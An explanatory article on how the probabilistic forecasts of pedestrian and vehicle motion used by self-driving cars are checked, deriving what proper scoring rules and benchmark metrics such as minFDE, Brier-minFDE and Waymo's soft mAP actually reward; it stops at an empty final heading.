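# Verifying the forecasts of human behaviour that autonomous systems use for safety decisions

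## How autonomous systems forecast people and what checking a forecast means

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and other machines that move among people have to forecast where those people will go next. Researchers call this task trajectory prediction or motion forecasting. Each forecast covers a few seconds, and the machine uses it to decide whether to brake, steer or carry on. A person can usually do several things next, so to be useful for safety, a forecast has to give the probability of each. Anyone who relies on those probabilities needs a way to check whether they are right. Most of the vocabulary for checking forecasts comes from meteorologists, who have debated how to do it for well over a century.

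### From the kerb to the brake

A self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead. The car will reach her in just under three seconds. A gentle stop, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 32 metres, so the car has roughly half a second to start braking gently. If it waits longer to see what she does, it can only make an emergency stop, and after about two seconds even that would be too late. The car therefore has to base its decision to brake on a forecast of her movement.

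Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company's driverless cars use sensor readings to choose a trajectory. One part of the software combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the objects around the car. A later part predicts what other road users will do and generates possible trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer then verifies the chosen trajectory before the car follows it.

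The predictor is the model that forecasts other people's movement, and the planner is the part that chooses the car's own movement. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the standard arrangement, in which the planner takes in the forecasts, excludes any path that could end in a collision and selects a safe one from the rest. Newer designs do both jobs with one large network, but engineers can still inspect the forecasts. For example, *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists predictions for other agents as an output of the company's model, alongside the driving actions.

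The predictor's forecast has to be multimodal, meaning that it gives the planner several distinct futures rather than a single best guess. A woman standing at the kerb may wait or cross, and the average of those two futures puts her half a step into the road, where she will almost certainly not be. Vehicles pose the same problem. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a car in a lane marked for both going straight on and turning left, whose past movement fits either future. Pedestrians are harder to forecast because no lane confines them, a child moves differently from an adult, and the sensors cannot detect much of what decides their next step, such as whom they are with and what they want.

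Multimodal forecasts come in three common forms. In the first, which many predictors use, the output is a fixed number K of paths, often six, each with a number called its confidence. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose predictors won two of Waymo's public forecasting competitions, defines the output this way, with each confidence between 0 and 1. The paper adds that the K confidences need not sum to 1, because uses such as planning need only their relative ranking.

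Other predictors output a probability density over positions. For each future moment the model gives a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds,

f(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K),

where x is a position on the ground, each μ is the centre of a cloud, each Σ describes its width and tilt, and the weights w sum to 1. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), a paper on robots that navigate through crowds, counts two-dimensional Gaussian clouds among the most widely used forms of output. It also warns against judging such a model by one path picked out of the cloud, since the planner learns how uncertain the forecast is from the shape of the whole distribution. A third group of predictors outputs samples: the software draws a number of complete futures at random, and their spread represents the uncertainty.

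The safety decision depends on the probability that the pedestrian will be in the car's lane before the car has passed, and all three forms of forecast can provide it. For K paths, it is the sum of the confidences of the paths that enter the lane, if those confidences behave as probabilities. For a density, it is the integral over the lane, and for samples, it is the share that enter the lane.

*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins et al., 2025) defines the task for every application as generating K plausible futures for each of N people from their observed positions over some past interval. A delivery robot on a pavement or a cart in a hospital corridor makes the same kind of forecast as a car. It moves more slowly and a collision usually does less harm, but it works closer to people, with no kerb between them.

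### One scene, one outcome

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.3 that the woman enters the lane, and she stays where she is. That outcome is consistent with a forecast of 0.3, but also with one of 0.003. Nobody can repeat the scene with the same person, light and traffic to count how often she enters the lane. A single case can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0 or 1.

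*Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists in the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, notes that a single probability forecast is difficult to verify, so checkers must use a set of forecasts and code each event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, defines a forecast as calibrated when the events to which it gives probability q happen with frequency q. When a calibrated predictor gives a 1% probability that a pedestrian will enter the lane, a pedestrian enters it on about one in a hundred such occasions.

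Calibration is necessary, but a calibrated predictor can still be nearly useless. If pedestrians step out in front of the car in 1,000 of a million encounters at kerbs, the base rate (how often the event happens overall) is 0.001. A predictor that outputs 0.001 every time is perfectly calibrated, but it does not distinguish one pedestrian from another. A second predictor might assign 0.05 to 10,000 of the encounters and about 0.0005 to the other 990,000. If 500 people step out in each group, this predictor is also calibrated, and the planner can use its forecasts to treat the two groups differently.

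The second predictor is sharper. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is. For a yes-or-no event, it is how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. It depends on the forecast alone, so a predictor can be sharp and wrong. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) repeats a maxim from earlier work in statistics that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

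*Forecast verification* cautions that pooling forecasts into one sample can mask differences in performance and bias the result towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather. On the road, the most common condition is an adult who waits. A predictor could understate the risk from children beside parked cars, slightly overstate it for everyone else, and still appear calibrated overall. Splitting the sample by group would reveal the error but leave fewer cases in each group. Weather services plot the results of such calibration checks in reliability diagrams.

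### Scores under which honesty pays

A single score for each predictor makes them easy to compare, but the choice of score affects what they learn to output. Weather forecasters graded by their superiors had learned to "hedge", forecasting whatever would earn the best grade instead of what they expected. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a United States Weather Bureau paper, looked for a score that would give them no reason to do this.

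A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number, which by the usual modern convention is a penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the definition that most later work follows. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. In the notation of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, where S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for reporting P when the truth follows Q, propriety means

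S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strict propriety means that the two sides are equal only when P = Q. For a neural network "honesty" is shorthand. A network has no belief to conceal, but training adjusts it to lower its average penalty, and under a strictly proper rule the lowest average belongs to the probabilities with which things really happen.

Two strictly proper scoring rules are the most common for yes-or-no events. Here p is the true probability, q is the reported probability, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

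Brier score = (q − y)²

Log score = −ln q if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not

The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on the forecast q, and the second is zero only at q = p. For the log score, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. Suppose the true probability that the woman at the kerb steps out is 0.3. The expected penalties for four possible reports are as follows, with the absolute error |q − y| for comparison.

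| Reported probability | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.639 |
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

Reporting the true probability scores best under both proper rules. Under absolute error the best report is 0, even though that rule looks just as reasonable. The teaching notes in *Proper Scoring Rules* include an exercise to show that this holds for any true probability below one half. A predictor trained on absolute error would learn that pedestrians at kerbs never step out. Brier's own example uses the same probability, with rain on 3 of 10 occasions. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42, and one of 0.2 scores 0.44. These scores are twice those in the table because Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain".

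The best attainable score in the table is 0.21, well above zero. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains that perfect probabilities earn a Brier score of 0 only if every event was certain or impossible beforehand, and that an observed score of 0 may be a sign that something has gone badly wrong. A Brier score therefore means little by itself, and evaluators use it to compare forecasters on the same cases.

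### The probability at which a precaution pays

How good do the probabilities have to be? That depends on what the planner does with them. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain the rule that meteorologists use, in a newsletter of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Someone can take a precaution at cost C, and without it will suffer a loss L if the event comes. The expected loss from doing nothing is pL. The precaution is worth its cost when pL is greater than C, which is to say when

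p > C/L.

This ratio is the action threshold. Palmer and Richardson apply the rule with a threshold of 0.1, which Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, treats as typical for users of weather warnings. A car's threshold is far lower. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down for her, the car should slow whenever the probability of hitting her exceeds 0.001. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold is one in a million.

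Safety then depends on whether very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose the true probability that she steps out is 0.002 and the predictor outputs 0.0005. An error of 0.0015 would be trivial in a forecast of rain, but here the true probability is above the threshold for slowing down and the prediction is below it. The car therefore keeps its speed, accepting an expected loss of 2 units to avoid a loss of 1.

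A ranking of paths is not enough for this rule. A predictor that ranks "waits" above "steps out" may give "steps out" a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001, and the right action differs between the two. A planner could do without probabilities by keeping clear of every path on the list, but it would then slow for almost everyone who stands near a road. A forecast made of 20 sampled futures has a related limit, because it cannot express a probability between 0 and 0.05. If the true probability that the pedestrian steps out is 0.001, there is a 98% chance that none of the 20 samples shows it.

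The rule makes two simplifications that matter for driving. It assumes that the precaution always works. If slowing down prevents only half of the collisions, the threshold doubles. The rule also minimises the average loss, and Stephenson shows that someone who is more worried about a very bad run than a poor average should warn more often. In his example, with 30 forecasts, a base rate of one in thirty and a threshold of one tenth, expected loss is lowest when warnings are issued on 8% of the occasions without an event, while extreme losses are lowest at 23%.

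Caution has a limit too. Let the base rate fall to one in 100,000 while the threshold stays at 0.001. Slowing for every pedestrian now costs 100 times as much as it saves. By Stephenson's condition, a warning system beats doing nothing only if

H/F > [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − s)/s],

where H is the share of events that it catches, F the share of non-events on which it raises a false alarm, r the ratio C/L and s the base rate. With these numbers the car has to brake about 100 times as readily for people who will step out as for people who will not.

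Making a car more cautious by inflating its forecasts seems wrong. *Forecast verification* allows that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences, and gives fog at airports as an example. But a car uses one forecast for several decisions, such as easing off, braking hard or swerving, and each has its own drawbacks and so its own threshold. All of these decisions can use the same calibrated probability, but inflating it would suit at most the one its designer had in mind. The threshold rule also depends on calibration. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove that C/L is the best threshold if the model is calibrated.

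### How averages hide the small probabilities

A strictly proper score gives the honest forecast the best expected score, but the margin may be too small to notice. Suppose an accident has a base rate of 0.001. A predictor that always outputs 0, which treats the accident as impossible, has a mean Brier score of 0.001. One that always outputs 0.001 has a mean score of 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999, which is better by only one part in a thousand. *Forecast verification* lists this as a known trait of the Brier score: the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good score without any real skill.

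In a small test, the wrong predictor may even get the better score. A run of 1,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing no event, and the predictor that always outputs 0 then gets a perfect score.

Two predictors can have similar Brier scores even when one is much more useful. In the earlier example of a million encounters, each slowdown adds a loss of 1 and each unprotected person adds a loss of 1,000. A constant forecast of 0.001 is exactly at the threshold for slowing, so always slowing and never slowing both give a total loss of one million. With the sharper predictor, the car slows 10,000 times and leaves 500 people unprotected, for a total loss of 510,000. This cuts the loss nearly in half, but the Brier score improves by only 2.4%, from 0.000999 to 0.000975.

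Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score is equivalent to the regret from bad decisions, averaged evenly over all cost ratios from 0 to 1. Ratios below 0.01 therefore get only one hundredth of the weight. For a car that acts at a threshold of 0.001, nearly all of the forecast's score depends on thresholds the car will never use. The log score weights each ratio c by 1/[c(1 − c)], so a ratio of 0.001 counts about 250 times as much as a ratio of 0.5. Flores and colleagues also derive versions of both scores that average only over a range of ratios chosen in advance, which would suit a planner whose costs are roughly known.

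Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that the score can favour a forecast of zero over a reasonable estimate of a small probability. If the true probability is 1/1000, Jewson considers a forecast of 1/400 a fair attempt and a forecast of 0 a failure. The Brier score ranks the 0 higher because its squared error from the true probability is 0.000001, compared with 0.00000225 for 1/400. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the score. That goes too far in theory, since both forecasts are wrong and a proper score guarantees only that the true probability scores better than either on average. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to depend on how the forecasts will be used. Their use in a car supports Jewson's objection. If the true probability is 0.002 and the car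 slows for forecasts above 0.001, a forecast of 0.005 correctly makes it slow and a forecast of 0 does not, yet the Brier score ranks the 0 higher.

The log score reverses the order. The constant forecast of 0.001 has an expected penalty of 0.0079. The constant forecast of zero has no penalty until the first pedestrian steps out, and then its total penalty becomes infinite. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, as it does for a planner near its threshold.

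The infinite penalty is awkward in practice because a single case can outweigh a million others, so programmers often put a floor under the probability before taking the logarithm. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, works out the effect of a floor of 0.001. If an event rarer than the floor happens, a forecast of 0 gets the same penalty as a forecast of the true probability. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast of 0 scores slightly better. With a true probability of 0.0005, the expected penalty is 0.0035 for reporting 0 and 0.0040 for reporting 0.0005. The score is no longer proper, because reporting 0 for such an event gives the best expected score. For a car that stands to lose 1,000,000 units, the action threshold is a thousand times lower than this floor.

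## What the benchmark metrics reward, shown mathematically

Developers compare predictors on public benchmarks, and rarely by the Brier or log score of a yes-or-no event. A company releases recordings of traffic, withholds the last seconds of some scenes, and ranks forecasts of those seconds on a leaderboard. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) names Argoverse 2, from the former self-driving company Argo AI, and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset as the two most popular benchmarks.

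We can work out what a metric rewards by considering a forecaster who knows the true probability of every future and cares only about the score. This forecaster reports those probabilities under a strictly proper scoring rule, but under most of the benchmark metrics a different report gives a better expected score, and a little algebra identifies that report.

### The distance to the nearest path

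*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 250,000 scenes, each 11 seconds long. The predictor receives five seconds of movement and forecasts the next six, for cars, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* task is harder because the predictor receives one second of movement and forecasts the next eight, for up to eight road users in a scene. Both benchmarks accept six paths per road user, each with a confidence.

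The basic measurement is the displacement error, which is the distance between the forecast position and the position actually reached. Averaged over the whole path it is called ADE, and at the end of the path FDE. With several paths to choose from, the benchmarks count only the closest. If x(k,t) is the position on path k at time t, and y(t) is the actual position, then

minADE = the smallest, over the K paths, of (1/T) Σ |x(k,t) − y(t)|

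minFDE = the smallest, over the K paths, of |x(k,T) − y(T)|

where the sum runs over the T time steps. If one of the six paths ends half a metre from where the pedestrian went, minFDE is 0.5 metres, wherever the other five ended. The benchmark then averages these numbers over all the road users it scores.

The miss rate is the share of road users for whom all six predicted paths end too far from their actual position. Argoverse 2 allows an error of 2 metres in any direction. Waymo uses a rectangle aligned with the road user's actual heading and changes its size with their initial speed. Below 1.4 metres per second, a walking pace, the rectangle is half as long and half as wide as it is above 11 metres per second. Two metres is a large error for a pedestrian. If the woman at the kerb takes two steps into the road and stops, the predicted path in which she waits at the kerb still ends within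 2 metres of her, and Argoverse 2 counts it as a hit.

Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, a separate benchmark, scores joint futures for pairs of road users that affect each other. It adds the two road users' errors within each joint future, then picks the future with the lowest total. If each car were scored separately, the closest path for each could come from a different future. A predictor could then forecast that both cars give way or that both go first, and still get a perfect score when one gives way and the other goes first, because each car's actual path is among those predicted for it.

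None of these metrics uses the confidences. A predictor could swap a confidence of 0.9 with one of 0.1 without changing its minADE, minFDE or miss rate.

### Where to put six paths

A forecaster who can choose the six paths freely should place them to minimise the expected distance from the outcome to the nearest path. Knoche and colleagues describe a method that draws many endpoints from the predicted distribution, then shifts six points until the average distance from each draw to its nearest point stops falling. Most of the paths end up where outcomes are most likely, and an unlikely outcome gets its own path only if it is very far from the others.

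Suppose a car will almost certainly stay in its lane, but its speed is uncertain, so that its final position is spread evenly over 12 metres of road. Six evenly spaced paths give an average error of 12/24 = 0.5 metres, and five give 12/20 = 0.6 metres. There is also a small probability p that the car swerves and ends up 10 metres from the nearest of these paths. Moving one path to cover the swerve costs about 0.1 metres in the usual case and saves 10 metres in the rare one. This is worthwhile only if

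10p > 0.1(1 − p),

or p greater than about 1%. A swerve with a probability of one in 200 gets no path at all. If the swerve ended only 3 metres from the nearest path, it would need a probability of about 3%.

The calculation uses probabilities and distances but does not account for harm. A planner with an action threshold of 0.001 needs a forecast that includes the swerve well before its probability reaches 1%, but the forecast with the best minFDE omits it.

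The miss rate rewards covering rare events even less. A model minimises it by choosing the six windows that together contain the most probability. On Argoverse 2 a window is 4 metres across, so six of them cover 24 metres of lane. A car's position is that uncertain after six seconds if its average speed could be up to 2 metres per second higher or lower than expected. If the position is spread evenly over those 24 metres, each window contains a sixth of the ordinary cases, so moving one window to the swerve lowers the miss rate only if the swerve's probability exceeds one in seven.

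### Random samples and the square root

Some predictors draw their paths at random instead of choosing them. Their developers also use the distance to the closest path as both a metric and a training objective, under the names "variety loss" and "Minimum over N". In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) showed that a forecaster gets the best result by sampling from a distribution that differs from the true one. With many samples, the best density is approximately the square root of the true density, rescaled to integrate to 1.

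Their argument is for positions on a line. Cut the line into short bins of equal width, and let p be the true probability of a bin and q the probability with which the forecaster samples from it. Of N samples, about Nq land in the bin. If the outcome falls there too, its distance to the nearest sample is roughly proportional to 1/(Nq), because twice as many samples leave gaps half as wide. The expected error is therefore proportional to

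Σ p/(Nq),

summed over the bins. The forecaster wants to minimise this sum, but the q's must add up to 1. At the minimum, no shift of a little probability from one bin to another can help, so p/q² must be the same in every bin. That makes q proportional to √p.

An extra sample can reduce the error much more in an empty region than in a crowded one, where another sample is already close to the outcome. The best-scoring forecaster therefore samples each position in proportion to the square root of its probability. If one position is 100 times as likely as another, the forecaster samples it only 10 times as often. If the true distribution is a bell curve, the forecaster samples from a bell curve that is 41% wider. Outcomes more than three true standard deviations from the centre then make up 3.4% of its samples, more than twelve times their true probability of 0.27%.

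People move on a surface, however, and a whole path has many coordinates. Thiede and Brahma write that their result holds in any number of dimensions provided that the nearest distance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. That condition fails beyond one dimension. In a plane, the number of samples within a given radius grows with the square of the radius, so four times as many samples are needed to halve the nearest distance. In d dimensions the distance is proportional to (Nq)^(−1/d), and the same minimisation gives

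q proportional to p^(d/(d+1)).

On a line, the density of samples should be proportional to the square root of the probability density. For endpoints on the ground, the power is 2/3, so a position 100 times as likely as another should get about 22 times as many samples. As the number of dimensions d grows, the distribution of samples gets closer to the true distribution.

This holds only when the samples are dense enough for the nearest one to be close by, which in ten dimensions takes far more than a few hundred. With very few samples the distortion can go the other way. For example, a forecaster with a single sample does best to always put it near the middle. Thiede and Brahma also ran a numerical test in ten dimensions and found, to their surprise, a best power close to one half even for small N, whereas the formula gives 10/11. The exact power for a realistic path is therefore uncertain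 and probably depends on how many ways of moving are really open to the person.

The square root fitted recordings of a Californian highway well. Thiede and Brahma trained a network on the closest of 100 samples and then raised its output density to various powers. A power of 2.00, which undoes a square root, gave the recorded movements the highest likelihood. Cars on a highway differ mainly in how far along the road they get, so the problem may be close to one-dimensional. For pedestrians on a street corner, the best powers were 2.50 and 1.63 at the first two time steps, and after that the correction no longer worked.

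### Two possible outcomes

Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, examined these metrics as scoring rules. They first proved that plain ADE, averaged over all the samples, is improper. If an outcome follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a forecaster who samples from that curve has an expected error of 1.13σ, because both the outcome and the sample vary. A forecaster who puts every sample at the centre is overconfident but gets a better score, with an expected error of 0.80σ.

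Counting only the closest sample removes this reward for overconfidence, but the resulting metric is also improper. Shahroudi and colleagues proved that averaging the errors of the two closest samples is improper too. They also proved that the closest sample's error goes to zero as the number of samples, K, grows, for any forecaster whose samples can land wherever the outcome can. With a large enough K, a good forecaster and one that scatters paths over the whole street would get nearly the same score.

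Their proof uses a case with just two outcomes, which also shows how badly small probabilities fare. Suppose the pedestrian steps out with probability p and otherwise waits. The forecaster draws K samples, each of which shows her stepping out with probability q. The error is 0 if at least one sample matches what she does and 1 if none does. If she steps out, all K samples are wrong with probability (1 − q)^K. If she waits, they are all wrong with probability q^K. The expected error is

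p(1 − q)^K + (1 − p)q^K.

Setting the slope in q to zero gives

(1 − p)q^(K−1) = p(1 − q)^(K−1),

and dividing one side by the other,

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(K−1)).

The best odds for sampling are the true odds raised to the power 1/(K − 1). With K = 2 the power is 1, so the best strategy is to sample each outcome at its true probability. Shahroudi and colleagues found that this is the only K for which the metric is strictly proper. With three or more samples, the best q lies between the true probability and one half, and it approaches one half as K grows. With a single sample, the power is undefined, and the best strategy is always to sample the likelier outcome. The table gives the best share of samples in which she steps out.

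| True probability | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 6 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 20% | 41% |
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 29% | 44% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 39% | 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 46% | 49% |

The incentive to oversample rare events is strong. For an event with a probability of 1% and K = 6, sampling the event honestly, 1% of the time, gives an expected error of 0.0094. Sampling it 29% of the time cuts the expected error to 0.0019, about a fifth as much.

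If a planner treats the share of samples as a probability, it will act as though almost every pedestrian were about to step out. The car would be cautious but of little use, because it would brake for everyone. The planner would also be much less able to distinguish between pedestrians whose risks differ, because true risks of 0.1% and 1%, a tenfold difference, become 20% and 29%. An engineer could in principle recover the true probabilities by reversing the formula, but only if the predictor had learned the optimum exactly and there were enough samples to measure small differences in q.

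Random sampling therefore exaggerates rare events, while a careful choice of six paths omits them, even though the metric and the forecaster's information are the same in both cases.

Shahroudi and colleagues recommend the energy score instead. It is the average distance from the samples to the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. The subtraction rewards spread, but only as much as the outcomes justify. In the bell curve example, the honest forecaster scores 1.128σ − 0.564σ = 0.564σ. The forecaster who puts every sample at the centre has no spread to subtract and still scores 0.80σ. The energy score is strictly proper, so no other distribution does as well as the true one.

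### Argoverse 2's confidence term

The main metric on Argoverse 2 does take confidences into account. Wilson and colleagues sort their leaderboard by Brier-minFDE, and Knoche and colleagues still name it as the benchmark's main metric in 2026. *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024) gives the formula,

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − c)²,

where c is the confidence of the path that ends closest to the actual endpoint. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) calls the added term the Brier score and considers it particularly valuable, because safe planning depends on accurate confidences.

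The term is only part of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including those that did not happen. The term does not directly count the other five confidences. If the six confidences could be set independently, the best strategy would be to give every path a confidence of 1. Argoverse 2's evaluation code prevents this by rescaling them to sum to 1, so raising one path's confidence lowers the others.

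Is the rescaling enough to make honesty the best policy? With two paths it is. If the confidences are c and 1 − c, the expected term is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², the ordinary Brier score for a yes-or-no event. With three paths it no longer works. Suppose the paths lie far apart and their true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Honest confidences give an expected term of

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.324.

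A forecaster who reports 2/3, 1/3 and 0 does better:

0.6 × (1/3)² + 0.3 × (2/3)² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.300.

No other report does as well as this one. Adding a little confidence to a path lowers the expected term at a rate proportional to p(1 − c), so the forecaster should keep shifting confidence towards the path where this product is largest. The shifting stops when the product is equal for all paths with any confidence. For the two likelier paths, it is then 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. For the rare path, it is only 0.1 even at zero confidence, so the forecaster has no reason to give that path any confidence.

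The full Brier score, which counts all three squared errors, ranks the two reports the other way round.

| Reported confidences | Argoverse 2's term | Full Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (honest) | 0.324 | 0.540 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.300 | 0.556 |

The same reasoning gives a simple sufficient condition for any number of paths. If the third most likely path is less than half as likely as the second, it and all less likely paths should get zero confidence. With six paths whose true probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01, the best confidences are about 0.71, 0.27, 0.02, 0, 0 and 0. The fourth path gets zero confidence even though it happens one time in ten. Using these confidences instead of the true probabilities lowers the expected term from 0.489 to 0.443.

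This result holds even if the paths lie close together. For any fixed set of six paths, the algebra is the same if p is the probability that a given path turns out to be the closest. The algebra assumes that the positions of the paths are already fixed, but in practice a network learns the positions and the confidences together.

These differences are large enough to matter in a competition. In the December 2022 leaderboard that Wilson and colleagues print, a predictor called BANet won with a score of 1.92, and the next two entries scored 1.95 and 1.96. One version of a rival called GANet had a lower minFDE than BANet (1.34 metres against 1.36), but BANet scored better overall because its confidence term was 0.56 against GANet's 0.62. In the example with three paths, the reward for giving the rare path zero probability is 0.024, close to the 0.03 gap between first and second place.

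A planner that sums the confidences of the paths entering its lane would underestimate the chance that someone enters it, because such a forecast lists the rare path but gives it a probability of zero. The algebra shows only that the leaderboard gives developers a reason to let their predictors do this. Measurements are needed to establish whether trained predictors actually do.

### Waymo's ranking score

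Waymo's motion prediction leaderboard ranks predictors by soft mAP, a version of the "mean average precision" used in research on detecting objects in images. The score is averaged over forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 seconds and over the types of road user. The miss rate is a secondary metric. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is holding no formal competitions in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open to new entries.

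The mAP calculation first sorts road users into eight groups by what they actually did: stayed still, went straight, veered left or right while going straight, turned left or right, or made a U-turn to either side. Within each group, it ranks the predicted paths for all road users in a single list, from highest confidence to lowest. A path counts as correct if it ends inside the window used to define a miss and no higher-confidence path for the same road user does. Paths that end outside the window count as wrong. Ordinary mAP also counts the road user's other paths inside the window as wrong, while soft mAP ignores them.

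An evaluator then works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of paths so far that are correct, and recall is the share of road users for whom a correct path has appeared. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve after standard smoothing, and mAP is the mean of the eight areas.

The confidences affect the score only by setting the order of the list. Waymo states this and does not require them to sum to 1. Any change that preserves the order leaves the score unchanged, so a developer could square all the confidences or divide them by 100 without changing their place on the leaderboard. But a planner that slows down when a confidence exceeds 0.001 would slow down at 0.02 and carry on at 0.0002, the same confidence divided by 100.

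Average precision still tests how well a predictor orders its confidences. As Knoche and colleagues point out, it depends on a global ranking across all scenes, not just the ranking of one pedestrian's six paths. To score well, a path with a confidence of 0.3 in one scene has to be more likely to be correct than a path with 0.2 in another. A predictor that ranks paths well across scenes can tell risky pedestrians from safe ones, which a constant forecast of the base rate cannot do. An engineer could then calibrate its confidences with an order-preserving correction without changing the mAP.

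The grouping is harder to defend because it depends on the outcome, which is unknown when the forecast is made. Suppose that every car at a junction goes straight with probability 0.99 and turns left with probability 0.01, and that the predictor gives each car one path of each kind. If it ranks "straight" above "left" for every car, the group of cars that went straight gets an average precision of 1. In the group that turned left, every wrong path ranks above every right one, so precision peaks at one half, and the average precision is also one half. The mean over the two groups is 0.75. If the predictor instead ranks "left" above "straight" for every car, the two groups swap scores, so in this example mAP is 0.75 whether the predictor favours the 99% future or the 1% future.

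Waymo's metric and the miss rate both reward spread-out paths, since a second path in the same window doesn't improve the score. minFDE rewards paths packed closely into the most likely region, where they reduce the usual error. Knoche and colleagues call these goals inherently conflicting. Their survey of current methods shows that developers building predictors for Argoverse 2 often train only the path that came closest to the real one, which matches the definition of minFDE. Developers building for Waymo often have the predictor generate 64 candidate paths and delete the ones that end too near a better candidate. One predictor, ModeSeq, is even trained using the benchmark's own definition of a correct path as the criterion.

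### The realism score for simulated traffic

Waymo's benchmark for simulated road users comes closer to scoring a whole distribution. Developers test driving software in simulators, where the simulated cars and pedestrians must react to the software's choices as real ones would. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim of forecasting as accurate movement and "mode covering", which means including all the main possibilities. The aim of simulation is "distributional realism", which means that things should happen as often in the simulator as they do on the road.

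Their starting point is the log score. The ideal simulator would minimise

−(1/n) Σ ln q(recorded future | recorded past),

averaged over n scenes, where q is the density that the simulator gives to what really happened. Nobody can compute this directly for dozens of road users over eight seconds, so the benchmark breaks it up. Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes the 2025 rules, which the current leaderboard still uses. Each entry supplies 32 simulated futures per scene. For each road user at each moment, the evaluator measures features such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and red lights crossed. The 32 values of a feature form a histogram or a smoothed curve, and the evaluator finds the likelihood of the recorded value under it. A weighted mean over the features gives the final score, and higher is better.

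If the score averages log likelihoods, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities does best by reporting them for each feature, because the log score is strictly proper. If it averages the likelihoods themselves, the forecaster does best by exaggerating the probability of the most likely outcome. Suppose that a collision happens in 1% of cases. A simulator that produces collisions at that rate gives the recorded outcome an average likelihood of 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.980, while one that never produces collisions gets 0.99. Waymo's description contains both a negative log likelihood and a final mean of likelihood scores, so some steps of the calculation may reward reporting the true probabilities more than others.

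Even with logarithms throughout, the score has two limitations for rare events. First, it checks each feature separately at each moment, so two simulators can get the same score even if only one produces the dangerous combination, such as a high speed and a short distance. Second, 32 futures, like the 20 samples considered earlier, will usually miss an event with a probability of 0.001. The likelihood assigned to that event then depends mainly on how the evaluator smooths the histogram.

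Other benchmarks have applied the log score to forecasts with a few paths. Woven Planet's *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module*, part of a toolkit for data from the ride-hailing company Lyft, includes a negative log-likelihood that combines all the paths and their confidences. When the paths are well separated, the part that depends on the confidences is −Σ p ln c, which is smallest when each confidence c equals the true probability p. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that minimum is 0.898. A forecast that gives the rare path a confidence of zero receives an enormous penalty whenever that path is taken.

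### The case for these metrics

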